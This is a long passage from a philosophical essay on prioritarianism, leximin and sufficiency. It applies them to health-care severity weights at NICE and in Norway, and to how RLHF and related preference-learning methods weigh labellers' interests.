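Deveaux (2017), in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms*, also challenges Frankfurt, citing studies that link large inequalities to low social mobility, low trust and greater health disparities. Frankfurt could accept this evidence and say that inequality is bad when it leaves people without enough health or security. He would then have to oppose much inequality in practice, while still denying that it matters in itself.

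### Separate persons and fellow citizens

It is rational for a person to put up with a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a worse month later, because the same person suffers and benefits. Rawls thinks utilitarians reach their view by treating society as if it were one person. In a passage that Otsuka and Voorhoeve quote, he concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

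The objection is strongest when we place a great burden on someone to provide small benefits for many people who are already much better off. The higher total is no comfort to the person who bears the burden.

We can't work out whom to help from the fact that people are separate. Nozick used the same fact to argue against redistribution, arguing that taxing one person to help another uses him for someone else's benefit. Prioritarians, like utilitarians, let gains to some people outweigh losses to others, and differ only in the weights they use. A utilitarian can agree that nothing compensates the person who loses and still believe that the larger gain matters more.

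Rawls therefore needs a further idea, reciprocity. Citizens produce the benefits of social life together, under institutions that shape their whole lives and that they can't easily leave. Since, on his view, nobody deserves their talents, equal shares are a natural starting point, and those who get more should do so on terms that those who get least can also accept. The lowest-paid have a reason to accept higher pay for surgeons if it improves their own prospects, but if it makes them poorer, the surgeons gain at their expense. Rawls also thought that it was too much to ask people to accept worse prospects for their entire lives just because others would gain more, and that a society which asked this could not count on their support.

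This ground explains better than any other why the worst-off have a claim against the people around them in particular. But it seems to leave out many of the people who most need help. Parfit points out that if shares go only to those who contribute, people too disabled to work have no claim, and neither do children or future generations. Broader versions cover everyone in a community but still exclude foreigners. Since the greatest inequalities are between countries, a view of this kind could require less redistribution worldwide than utilitarianism does.

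Rawls can reply that he was starting with the simplest case, which is a reasonable way to build a theory. He assumed that all citizens could cooperate over a complete life, and left severe disability and duties to other societies for later. He can also reply that people count as citizens whether or not they are productive. But if we help a severely disabled person because she is a citizen, or because she needs help, her contribution is no longer the reason. Reciprocity therefore supports priority for the lowest-paid worker much better than for Sen's disabled person.

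### Could a utilitarian accept any of these grounds?

Parfit's ground is the easiest to judge because it is the weight claim itself: benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. This contradicts utilitarianism, so a utilitarian can at most treat it as a useful heuristic, as Chappell suggests.

Someone who maximises total welfare can accept much of what Nagel, Scanlon and Adler say about claims. She can compare people's claims in pairs and explain her decision to whoever loses, as long as the strength of a claim depends only on the size of the gain. If it also depends on how well off the claimant is, she will sometimes have to choose the smaller total.

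A utilitarian can also be an egalitarian in the sense of being impartial, and she can oppose inequality because of the harm that Deveaux describes. She might follow Sidgwick and use equality to choose between outcomes with the same total welfare. But if unfairness is bad in itself, as Temkin believes, then reducing it must be worth giving up at least a little total welfare, which she can't accept.

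She can accommodate needs more easily. She could say that being able to move around is itself part of a good life, so the wheelchair adds much more than four units. If it adds more than five, she will buy it, but only because it is then the larger benefit. If the original figures are right, she has to pay for the music lessons. For the same reason, she can't give people below Frankfurt's or Crisp's threshold more priority than the size of their gains justifies.

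Someone who wants to maximise total welfare can agree with Rawls that people are separate and that one person's gain never makes up for another's loss, but deny that this makes it wrong to add the gains and losses together. She can also support fair terms between citizens, because people who feel cheated make bad neighbours and unstable societies. But if the poorest citizens would put up with less, and others would gain more than the poorest lost, she would have to let the poorest have less.

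## How much priority do these grounds support?

Anyone who accepts one of these grounds still has to decide how strong the priority should be. Taken literally, a "first claim" means we should help the worst-off before anyone else, however much other people lose as a result. It could also mean only that benefits to the worst-off count for more, in which case a large enough benefit to someone else can still outweigh a benefit to them.

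### Absolute priority

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests leximin with the case of Darsh, who has a serious chronic illness and occasional tension headaches. Everyone in a large group has the same illness without the headaches, so they are slightly better off than he is. We can use a pill either to stop Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse or to cure the whole group. Suppose Darsh would be at 9.9 with the pill and 9.8 without it, while the cure would raise a thousand other people from 10 to 50. Leximin requires us to give Darsh the pill, and would still require it if the cure helped a million people.

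Rawls could set this case aside because he applied his rule to the worst-off group in a society, not to single patients. But the choice would look no better if a whole group of people were in Darsh's position.

We could instead limit absolute priority to people below some threshold of welfare. If the threshold is 20, Darsh and the others all start below it, so we may weigh their benefits against each other, and any ordinary weighting favours the cure. But if the threshold is 10, the level of a life that meets basic needs and contains nothing else worth having, Darsh is just below it and the others are exactly on it, so his headaches again take priority over the cure. Raising the threshold moves the problem to people near the new threshold.

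Someone who gives priority to needs rather than to low welfare has a better answer. A serious illness is an urgent need, unlike a slightly worse headache, so the group should get the pill. Absolute priority for urgent needs is still hard to accept when meeting them is very expensive. It would require us to buy a dying man one more hour without pain, even if the same money could make life much happier for a million people who already have what they need.

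### How much extra weight?

If absolute priority is too strong, we need to know how much extra weight is enough. Nagel's case of the two children is a useful test, because many people share his view that the family has a strong reason to move to the city for the second child's sake. A prioritarian who adds up the logarithms of the children's welfare levels still chooses the suburb. Adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the welfare levels, and the product is 225 (25 × 9) in the suburb and 200 (20 × 10) in the city.

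We can adjust the strength of the priority by applying economists' formula for money to welfare, with γ in place of η. The moral weight of one more unit of welfare is then proportional to 1/w^γ. The square root corresponds to a γ of 0.5, the logarithm to 1 and −1/w to 2. The family should move to the city only if γ is above about 1.9. This threshold rises to about 2.7 with Nagel's third child included, and to about 18 with a million healthy children.

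| γ | Weight of a unit at 10 compared with a unit at 20 | Two children | Three children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | Suburb | Suburb |
| 1 | 2 times | Suburb | Suburb |
| 2 | 4 times | City | Suburb |
| 3 | 8 times | City | City |

A γ high enough for the city also limits how much one person's gains can count. Suppose two people are both at 10. For a −1/w prioritarian, any gain to one of them is worth less than 1/10, because −1/w starts at −1/10 and never reaches zero. If the other person falls from 10 to 5, the loss is exactly 1/10. So (10, 10) is better than (5, 1,000,000), or any other outcome that leaves one person at 5. If the units are years of good life, no increase in one person's lifespan could justify taking five years from the other.

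### Small gains for many people

Even with this much priority, a benefit to better-off people, however small, outweighs a large benefit to someone badly off if enough people receive it. For the −1/w prioritarian, raising someone from 1 to 2 is worth 0.5, and raising someone from 100 to 100.01 is worth about a millionth, so the second benefit outweighs the first if slightly more than half a million people receive it. If welfare is measured in years of good life, this prioritarian would let someone die after one year instead of two so that those people, who would otherwise live to 100, could each have less than four extra days. A utilitarian would do this for just over a hundred people.

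Scanlon's view that no number of football viewers could outweigh Jones's electric shocks suggests that something has gone wrong here. Leximin avoids the problem, but only by giving Darsh the pill. We might hope for an intermediate rule that lets large benefits to many people outweigh a small loss to the worst-off person, but never lets trivial benefits, however many, outweigh a large one.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, show how hard it is to find one. They prove that no ranking of outcomes meets all four of these conditions:

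- For any gain to a very badly off person, there is some loss to each of the best-off people that is small enough to be worth imposing, however many of them there are.
- In a large enough population, a small enough loss to one person is worth imposing if everyone else gains enough.
- Adding the same number of exact copies of everyone to both outcomes does not change which is better.
- The ranking never goes in a circle.

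Their example has 500 people, of whom 100 are at 0 and 400 at 200. Suppose raising one poor person from 0 to 3 is worth a loss of 1 unit for each rich person. We do this for each poor person in turn. Each step is an improvement by the first condition. After a hundred steps, the poor are all at 3 and the rich are all at 100.

In a five-person example, the two outcomes are (3, 100, 100, 100, 100) and (0, 200, 200, 200, 200). One person loses 3 in the second outcome and the other four gain 100 each, so suppose the second condition makes the second outcome better. If we replace each person with a hundred copies, the second outcome becomes the start of the 500-person example and the first becomes its end. The third condition then makes the start better than the end, although we reached the end by a series of improvements. Changing the figures does not avoid this contradiction, because the proof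 works for any sizes of gain and loss that the conditions might use.

Utilitarians and prioritarians reject the first condition, and defenders of leximin reject the second. Fleurbaey and colleagues also examine ways of rejecting the others. One is to double the weight at each step down the ranking from best-off to worst-off. The worst-off person's weight then exceeds everyone else's combined, so the first condition holds. But this rule ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15, and ranks (3, 3, 10, 10) below (5, 5, 5, 5), by 66 to 75. Two identical towns that each chose the unequal outcome under this rule would have to switch to the equal one if they merged.

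Another approach, which the authors draw from Nagel and Scanlon, compares complaints. A person's complaint against an outcome is the weighted welfare she loses by not getting the alternative, and of two outcomes we choose the one whose largest complaint is smaller. If we weight welfare by taking its square root, (1, 1, 15) is better than (1, 0, 17), which is better than (0, 0, 25), which is better than (1, 1, 15). We could avoid this cycle by measuring each complaint against the best that the person could get from any available option. We should then choose (1, 0, 17) from the three. But if (0, 0, 25) becomes unavailable, we have to switch to (1, 1, 15), even though we would not have chosen (0, 0, 25) anyway. The authors could not agree about whether this kind of switch is acceptable.

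They also show that the conflict disappears if the second condition applies only to gains below a poverty line. No gain above the line can then outweigh a loss to someone below it, so this is again absolute priority below a threshold, with the same implication about Darsh's headaches.

The 500-person example gives a reason to doubt the first condition. One unit means little to someone at 200, so each step looks harmless. But by the end, 400 people have each lost half their welfare so that 100 people could gain 3 units each. Anyone who objects to that result thinks small losses can add up. A prioritarian can likewise say that very small benefits to very many people can add up, though this does not make the case of the four extra days any easier to accept.

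### When small judgements have large consequences

Nebel and Stefánsson (2022), in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, raise a different problem for moderate priority. Suppose Ann and Bob are both at 50, and we could move Ann to 49.1 and Bob to 51. The total would rise by a tenth of a unit, but Ann would become worse off than Bob. It seems reasonable to refuse. But if we are prioritarians and would refuse whatever level they both started from, we must also refuse to let Ann fall by 8 units, however much Bob would gain.

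The proof is simple arithmetic. Suppose the last unit below their current level has a weight of 1. Since we refuse the trade, Bob's next unit must count for less than the nine-tenths of a unit that Ann would lose, and so for less than 0.9. The same is true at every level, so the unit after that counts for less than 0.81, and so on. All the units Bob could ever gain therefore add up to less than 9. Below the current level, each unit counts for more than 1/0.9 times as much as the one above it, so the 8 units Ann would lose add up to more than 11.

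A prioritarian may answer that we should refuse the small trade only when people are fairly badly off. That makes the result less extreme but does not remove it. If we refuse at every level up to 100, we must prefer an outcome with everyone at 75 to one with half the people at 55 and half at 977. For a prioritarian who uses the formula with γ, a single judgement determines every other case. Refusing the trade at 50 requires a γ of about 5.6, so no gain to Bob could justify letting Ann fall from 50 to 42.

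Weighting people by their rank does not solve the problem either. Suppose a defender of a generalised Gini rule would refuse the same small trade between any two neighbours in a ranking of 10,000 people. She must then prefer perfect equality to an outcome in which half the people have 2 units less and the other half have over 10^229 units more.

Nebel and Stefánsson think there are three ways to respond. We can look for another theory, which they would prefer, though they are pessimistic about finding one. We can accept the extreme results, but then it is unclear why we should reject leximin for being extreme. Or we can accept the small trades, which brings us closer to utilitarianism.

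The third response requires a prioritarian to give up less than it seems to. The −1/w prioritarian, who sends Nagel's family to the city, refuses the trade between Ann and Bob only if they start below 18, so she accepts it at 50. We should expect this from someone who thinks that priority matters most for people who are badly off, and it is not obvious that losing less than a year from a fifty-year life is serious enough to justify refusing the trade. But she still has to say that no gain could justify halving the welfare of one of two equally well-off people. If she finds that unacceptable, she needs a γ below 2, which leaves only the narrow range between 1.9 and 2.

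Utilitarians face a version of the dilemma about money. Suppose a utilitarian thinks that, at any level of wealth up to $100,000, taking $500 from one of two equally wealthy people to give the other $1,000 would lower total welfare, only because extra money does less good the more one has. By the same arithmetic, she must think that two people with $75,000 each have more total welfare than one with $67,000 and another with $17 trillion. If that is absurd, diminishing marginal utility cannot be her whole reason for opposing small inequalities. She could also appeal to the envy that inequality causes or the political power of the rich, or she could admit that small inequalities do little harm.

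### Severity weights in health care

Health services have to put a number on how much priority the worst-off get. Many measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in perfect health is one QALY, and a year at half that quality is 0.5. Suppose £1 million could buy 20 QALYs for people who are dying or 30 for people with a milder illness. Someone who maximises QALYs will fund treatment for the milder illness.

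The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which new treatments the health service in England must fund, gives extra weight to severe conditions. *Technical Support Document 23* (Wailoo 2024, updated September 2026) explains how to measure severity. The shortfall is the estimated difference between the QALYs patients can expect over the rest of their lives with current care and the QALYs other people of the same age and sex can expect. Patients get whichever weight in the table is higher.

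| Weight for each QALY gained | Share of future QALYs lost | Number of QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 85% | Under 12 |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | 95% or more | 18 or more |

With a weight of 1.7, the 20 QALYs for dying patients count as 34 and win. With 1.2 they count as 24 and lose.

In Wailoo's example, a condition strikes at 20, halves quality of life and causes death at 70 instead of 80. Patients can expect 25 QALYs instead of 60, a loss of 35, or 58 per cent. But NICE discounts future years at 3.5 per cent a year, which reduces the loss to about 13 QALYs and the weight from 1.7 to 1.2.

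This measure ignores past health and everything in life apart from health. Someone who has been ill since birth gets no extra weight for those years, while someone who falls fatally ill at 65 after a wonderful life can get the highest weight. The weights therefore favour people who urgently need treatment over people whose lives go worst. An earlier Norwegian commission proposed counting health over a whole lifetime, which is closer to what prioritarians want, but the idea met with hostility and a second commission replaced it.

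Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues explain in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* that NICE chose its weights so that their average would match that of an older rule, and the change would cost roughly nothing. It did not derive them from a view about how much priority is right. The older rule gave a weight of about 1.7 to treatments that added at least three months to the lives of patients with less than two years to live. In 91 decisions under the new system, 59 treatments got no extra weight, 22 got 1.2 and 10 got 1.7. The average was 1.125, almost the same as before.

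Norway goes further. Under NOMA's *Submission guidelines For Single Technology Assessment of Medicinal Products* (2018, updated in July 2026), the medicines agency assesses new drugs by their benefit, their use of resources and the severity of the illness. Tranvåg (2022) lists six classes of severity, with weights that rise in equal steps from 1 for a loss of under 4 QALYs to 3 for a loss of over 20. Committees preparing a government white paper suggested these weights after reviewing surveys of how much people dislike inequality. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, officials informally accept costs of 275,000 to 825,000 kroner per QALY, a threefold range they had not adjusted since 2015.

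### What the public supports

In 2025, NICE commissioned four workshops with members of the public, 23 of whom attended all of them. Many accepted from the start that severe conditions should get extra weight. They became more cautious when they learned that funding a new treatment means giving up other care, and many came to think that NICE should use the weights sparingly, for highly effective treatments. They also found the cut-offs arbitrary, and some asked for a sliding scale. Their objection is reasonable, since the weight jumps from 1.2 to 1.7 when a patient group's loss of future health rises from 94 to 95 per cent.

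In *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales*, Hayes, Radu and colleagues asked a representative sample how they would trade health gains for some patients against gains for others. The 990 complete responses suggest that concern for severity starts at much lower levels of health loss than NICE's weights do. *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?* reports that people on average called a condition severe at a loss of about 50 per cent and very severe at about 65 per cent, where the median weight levelled off at 1.75. OHE, the institute that published the research, discloses that the pharmaceutical industry's trade association funded it. The association's members would gain from more generous weights.

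So the survey supports a top weight very close to NICE's, but for many more patients. The levelling off also counts against the idea that most people want priority to keep growing as patients get worse. Nord's participants gave the worst-off a fivefold weight, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. In *Balancing cost effectiveness with societal values*, a Norwegian survey from April 2024, 94 per cent of respondents also supported prioritising treatments that maximise health gains.

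NICE does not plan to change its weights immediately. A larger study of public preferences began in January 2026, and the study's final report is expected at the end of 2027 (NICE, *Questions from the public*, 2026).

None of these weights would make moving to the city the better choice in Nagel's example of the two children. The first child would lose five units there, while the second child's one-unit gain would count as 1.7 units with NICE's highest weight, 3 with Norway's and 5 with Nord's, which would only produce a tie.

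## What do methods that learn from many people's preferences maximise?

Health services publish the weights they give to different patients. Developers of AI assistants also have to combine the interests of people who disagree, but under the usual method they don't choose weights. They collect people's judgements of the assistant's answers, pool them and train the model on the result, so the training procedure determines how much each person's preferences count. This does not in general maximise the total welfare of the people who gave the judgements, and a method that did would still be unable to identify which of them was worst-off.

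### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. RLHF starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers repeat this with many prompts and many people, and pool the choices without regard to who made them.

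They then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a single number. They infer these numbers from people's choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference in their utilities. If the difference is d, the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Someone chooses between equally good answers at random, but picks an answer that is 1 unit better 73 per cent of the time and one that is 3 units better 95 per cent of the time. The fitted rewards are the ones that make the pooled labels most probable.

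Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers that earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Halpern and colleagues warn that when the penalty is weak, even a small difference in reward can shift most of the probability to one answer.

This makes good sense if the labellers want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, because pooling averages those out. But when they want different things, the same calculation determines whose preferences prevail.

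### When the smaller total wins

Suppose 70 people prefer answer A by 1 unit of welfare and 30 prefer answer B by 3. Total welfare is then 20 units higher with B (90 − 70). If all 100 label the pair, each of the 70 chooses A with probability 0.731 and each of the 30 with probability 0.047. The expected share of labels for A is therefore 0.526, and the best-fitting reward is 0.104 units higher for A than for B. With a weak enough penalty, the trained model will give A nearly every time.

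A label cannot carry much information about how strongly someone feels. Compared with someone who chooses by tossing a coin, a person who prefers A by 1 unit gives A 0.231 more labels per comparison on average, and a person who prefers B by 3 units gives B 0.453 more. A preference three times as strong therefore counts only about twice as much. No preference can add more than 0.5, since the most anyone can do is choose the same option every time. If the 30 preferred B by 1,000 units, the total would favour B by 30,000 to 70, but A would still get 51.2 per cent of the labels. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a case like this to show that the loss of welfare from pooling has no upper limit.

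Pooled labels follow total welfare best when people have little at stake and so are close to indifferent. If everyone's preferences were a tenth as strong, A would get 49.5 per cent of the labels and B would rightly win. If they were ten times as strong, everyone would label consistently and A would win by 70 to 30, as in a majority vote.

This discounting and prioritarianism both use a curve that flattens, but a prioritarian discounts benefits to people who are already well off, whereas pooled training discounts large differences at any level of welfare. That can work against the worst-off. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have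 high incomes and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The richer students gain slightly, and the poorer ones may not learn how they could afford college. Maximising total welfare would have helped the poorer students, as utilitarians say it usually does.

### Ranking answers by the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when there are more than two answers, pooled training with plenty of data and a flexible enough reward model ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer picked at random.

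The proof relies on the fact that when the rewards fit the labels as well as possible, each answer's predicted rate of winning comparisons equals its actual rate. Otherwise, raising or lowering its reward would improve the fit. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted rate against the same competitors, so ranking the answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual rate. Halpern and colleagues trace the proof's central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work came long before anyone applied the equation to language models.

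Suppose 60 people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, 40 rank them B, C, A, and everyone labels comparisons according to their ranking. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the other answers. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70 per cent, so B gets the highest reward. If the developers had left out C, A would have got the highest reward, even though nobody ranks C above B.

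One could defend this result on behalf of the 40, who rank A last. Because they place C between B and A, the Borda count in effect assumes that they care more than the 60 do. But C might be barely better than A, in which case they don't care more. The ranking also depends on which answers the model wrote. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and that adding near-duplicates can change the rewards of the other answers.

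Sometimes no single set of rewards can fit the labels. In an example from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), two-thirds of labels favour the first answer over the second, two-thirds the second over the third, and two-thirds the third over the first. This can happen even if every labeller is consistent. The best fit then gives all three answers the same reward, which hides the disagreement.

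Real reward models are also less flexible than the theorem requires, because they must score every answer with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model restricted in this way can rank answer A above answer B even when every labeller prefers B. Utilitarians, prioritarians and defenders of leximin would all object to that ranking if the labels reflect people's welfare.

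### How much welfare can pooling lose?

A better algorithm cannot always correct this error. If 100 people all preferred A by 0.104 units, they too would give A 52.6 per cent of the labels, but here total welfare would favour A. If each person labels the pair only once and nobody knows who belongs to which group, the two populations produce the same data, so no method can be right about both.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and β represents how reliably people choose the answer they prefer.

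An example with a β of 10 and a population of 2,100 shows how the worst case arises. For 100 people, one special answer is worth 1 and every other answer is worth nothing. For the other 2,000, the special answer is worth nothing and every other answer is worth 0.01. The special answer would produce a total of 100, and any other answer a total of 20. But the few strong preferences and the many weak ones balance, so the labels split almost exactly in half in every comparison, and a developer with one label from each person could only guess which answer is special.

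| Method | Worst-case distortion when β is large |
|---|---|
| Any method with one label per person | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 |
| RLHF with no limit on drift | At least about β, and at most of the order of β² |
| RLHF with a limit on drift | Can grow exponentially with β |

Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other mixture, without assigning a reward to each answer. The table shows that no method with one label per person can have a better guarantee, but this guarantee covers only the worst case. In the example with 70 and 30 people, A wins 52.6 per cent of the comparisons, so Nash learning also chooses A.

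These populations are built to make each method fail, so the figures don't measure how much welfare a typical system loses. They also measure only average welfare, so a method that always achieved the highest possible average would score a perfect 1, however unequally it spread the benefits.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues try to recover the average by assuming limits on how people can differ. Their sign estimator finds rewards whose order agrees with as many labels as possible, regardless of how large the majority is for each answer. They prove that this ranks answers by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. This holds because most labels in such a population favour whichever answer has the higher average.

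Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each modelled on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs, and the researchers treated utilities fitted to these estimates as the truth. Standard RLHF disagreed with the true average about 12 per cent of the time, and the sign estimator about 8 per cent. When the researchers increased the variation between people twelvefold, the figures rose to 18 and 11 per cent.

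That is a useful gain for a small change in training, and the simulated population did not have to satisfy the symmetry assumption. But the sign estimator still picks A in the case of the 70 and the 30, because most labels favour A, even though people prefer B by 0.2 units on average. The assumption fails here because each of the 70 is 1.2 units from that average in one direction, while each of the 30 is 2.8 units from it in the other. It fails when a minority has much more at stake than everyone else, and someone who cares about total welfare most needs the method to work in those cases.

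Aouad and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, RLHF gives people less weight the more confidently they choose. But they go too far in saying that RLHF ignores the people with the strongest preferences. In the example, a person's influence eventually stops growing as her preference gets stronger, but it never shrinks.

### Asking someone at random

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that pooled training has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as drawing a labeller at random for each question and doing what that person says. The proof assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features of an answer, and that people ask the trained model the same mix of questions that the labellers saw.

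The example of the 70 and the 30 shows why. A randomly drawn person has a 52.6 per cent chance of choosing A, and a model that chooses between the answers with the probabilities its rewards imply will also give A 52.6 per cent of the time. (If developers optimise harder, the model moves away from this lottery towards always giving A.)

Drawing someone at random is fair in one respect, since everybody in the pool has a chance to decide. But people who have more at stake or are worse off don't get a greater chance. The chances also depend on who labels, so a developer who recruits mostly from rich families gives those families more influence, whether or not it means to.

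The loss of welfare can again be unlimited in theory, when a few people care a great deal and everyone else cares slightly about the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that this pattern did not generally arise in their four sets of human choices, about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. This is somewhat reassuring about the size of the problem, but they estimated the strength of people's preferences from comparisons, which are a poor guide to it. Some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data would do worse than if the model chose at random, both under pooled training and under the model that maximised total welfare.

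### Does Harsanyi's theorem justify the target?

Aouad et al. and Wojtowicz et al. both treat a sum of utilities as the right thing to maximise, and cite Harsanyi's aggregation theorem as a justification. Aouad et al. add in a footnote that their utilities concern outcomes that are certain, while Harsanyi's concern gambles.

This difference matters because the Bradley–Terry numbers represent only how consistently a person chooses between two answers in front of her. If her labels put three answers at 0, 1 and 4, a developer who takes these numbers for Harsanyi's utilities will conclude that an even chance of the best and the worst answer, worth 2 on average, is better for her than the middle one for certain. But she may well prefer the middle one, and her labels don't rule that out. Even if she were the only user, maximising expected reward could then give her a gamble she would rationally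 refuse, which would violate ex ante Pareto, one of Harsanyi's premises. Users do face such gambles, because language models choose their answers partly at random.

*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes that comparisons between people enter Harsanyi's theorem through the weights in the sum, which the theorem does not specify. The Bradley–Terry model sets them by defining one unit of utility as the difference at which a person picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time. A careful labeller will therefore seem to have stronger preferences than a careless one who would gain just as much.

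Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make a similar point about a single person in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Someone might almost always prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

The authors could drop the appeal to Harsanyi and assume that total welfare is what matters. Their criticisms of pooled training would be just as good, but they would give no reason to prefer total welfare to a prioritarian target.

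### Levels of welfare leave no trace

If developers solved all these problems and knew exactly how much each person gains or loses from every answer, they could maximise the total. They still could not identify the worst-off, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between a person's utilities. Adding the same constant to all of her utilities leaves those differences unchanged, so her labels are exactly as likely as before.

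The table shows two possible sets of welfare levels for the 70 and the 30. The 30 are 50 units better off in the second row than in the first, whichever answer the model gives.

| 70 people | 30 people | Labels for A | Higher total | Prioritarian, g(w) = −1/w | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 11, B 10 | A 2, B 5 | 52.6% | B, by 20 | B | B |
| A 11, B 10 | A 52, B 55 | 52.6% | B, by 20 | A | A |

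The extra 50 units make no difference to a utilitarian, but prioritarians and defenders of leximin need to know which row is true, and they can't learn this from the labels. More labels would not help, nor would knowing who gave each one. The argument applies to every method that learns only from people's comparisons, if each person's choices depend only on differences in their own utility.

Such methods do not necessarily favour the better off. In the first row, a method that recovered the total would choose the answer best for the worst-off.

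A common unit for different people's utilities would not solve the problem, because it fixes each person's utilities only up to an additive constant. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) develops a theory of such units.

Researchers often assume the missing zero. Gölz and colleagues keep everyone's utilities between 0 and 1, Aouad and colleagues assume an option that is worth zero to everyone, and Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's gain over a random choice between the answers. A shared zero is harmless for comparing totals but misleading for identifying who is worst-off. If we set B to zero for everyone in the table, A is worth 1 to the 70 and −3 to the 30. The 30 then look like the worst-off people under A in both rows, although they are at 52 in the second row.

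Labellers who care about the worst-off may be unable to express that in their choices when they judge each comparison separately. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a system that must give each of two goods to one of two people. A labeller who wants each person to get one good has no reason to favour either person when she considers each good separately. Her labels look the same as those of someone who doesn't care how the goods are divided.

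### What could richer data add?

Developers can learn more about how people's preferences differ by asking each person for more than one comparison. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but a more egalitarian rule would choose the first answer. With one label from each person, the result is an even split, the same as if everyone were indifferent. They report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under certain conditions, to work out how preferences vary across the population and then maximise any welfare function. But the models behind this result get their utility levels by assuming that utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, which makes an answer whose features are all zero worth zero to everyone.

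Another approach is to ask people how strong their preferences are. Whitfill and Slocum had five labellers say how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 per cent less error than a model trained on choices alone. If the 70 and the 30 reported amounts in proportion to their welfare, an average of the amounts would correctly favour B.

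But poorer people will usually pay less for the same benefit. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by how much they typically vary, which reduces this bias but also hides that good answers may matter more to some people than to others. They intend their method to serve a single developer's preferences, so they don't have to settle how to compare people. And the amount someone would pay to move from one answer to another still measures only the difference in how much they value the two.

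Ratings on a fixed scale look more like levels of welfare than preferences do, but a low score may come from a harsh rater. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts' average scores for aesthetic quality ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each expert's scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. Even a perfectly calibrated rating would measure how good an answer is rather than how well the person's life is going, so someone whose life is going badly could still give an excellent answer a high rating.

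To find out who is badly off, developers would need information about people's lives, such as their health, income or satisfaction, and a defensible way to turn it into a measure of welfare. For the college chatbot, asking students one question about family income would reveal more about which of them are worst-off than asking them to compare any number of the chatbot's answers.

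## Can a learned objective be made to protect the worst-off?

Researchers who want to protect the people that pooled training overlooks have usually changed the training objective instead of asking about people's lives. Their methods give more weight to the people the model serves worst. But those people are not necessarily the worst-off, so protecting them can leave the worst-off with less than maximising total welfare would.

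### Raising the lowest reward

The best-known proposal comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They fit a separate reward model to each group of users, then train the language model to maximise

min over groups u of Rᵤ(π) − β × D(π)

Here π is the language model, Rᵤ(π) is the average reward its answers get from group u's reward model, D(π) measures how far π has drifted from the original model, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

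If developers don't know which group each user belongs to, they can infer it from users' choices. They start with several reward models, assign each user to the one that best predicts their choices, refit each model to its assigned users, and repeat until the assignments stop changing. Then, at each step of training the language model, they find the group with the lowest average reward and adjust the language model to raise that reward.

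Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small language model. In their simulated preference data, 80 per cent favoured positive reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced positive, short ones. These preferences were easy to satisfy together, because a short review can still be positive.

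They also tested a larger model, Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 to simulate the labellers and judge the results on 50 prompts. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original for two groups with different tastes.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, first group 10 times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |

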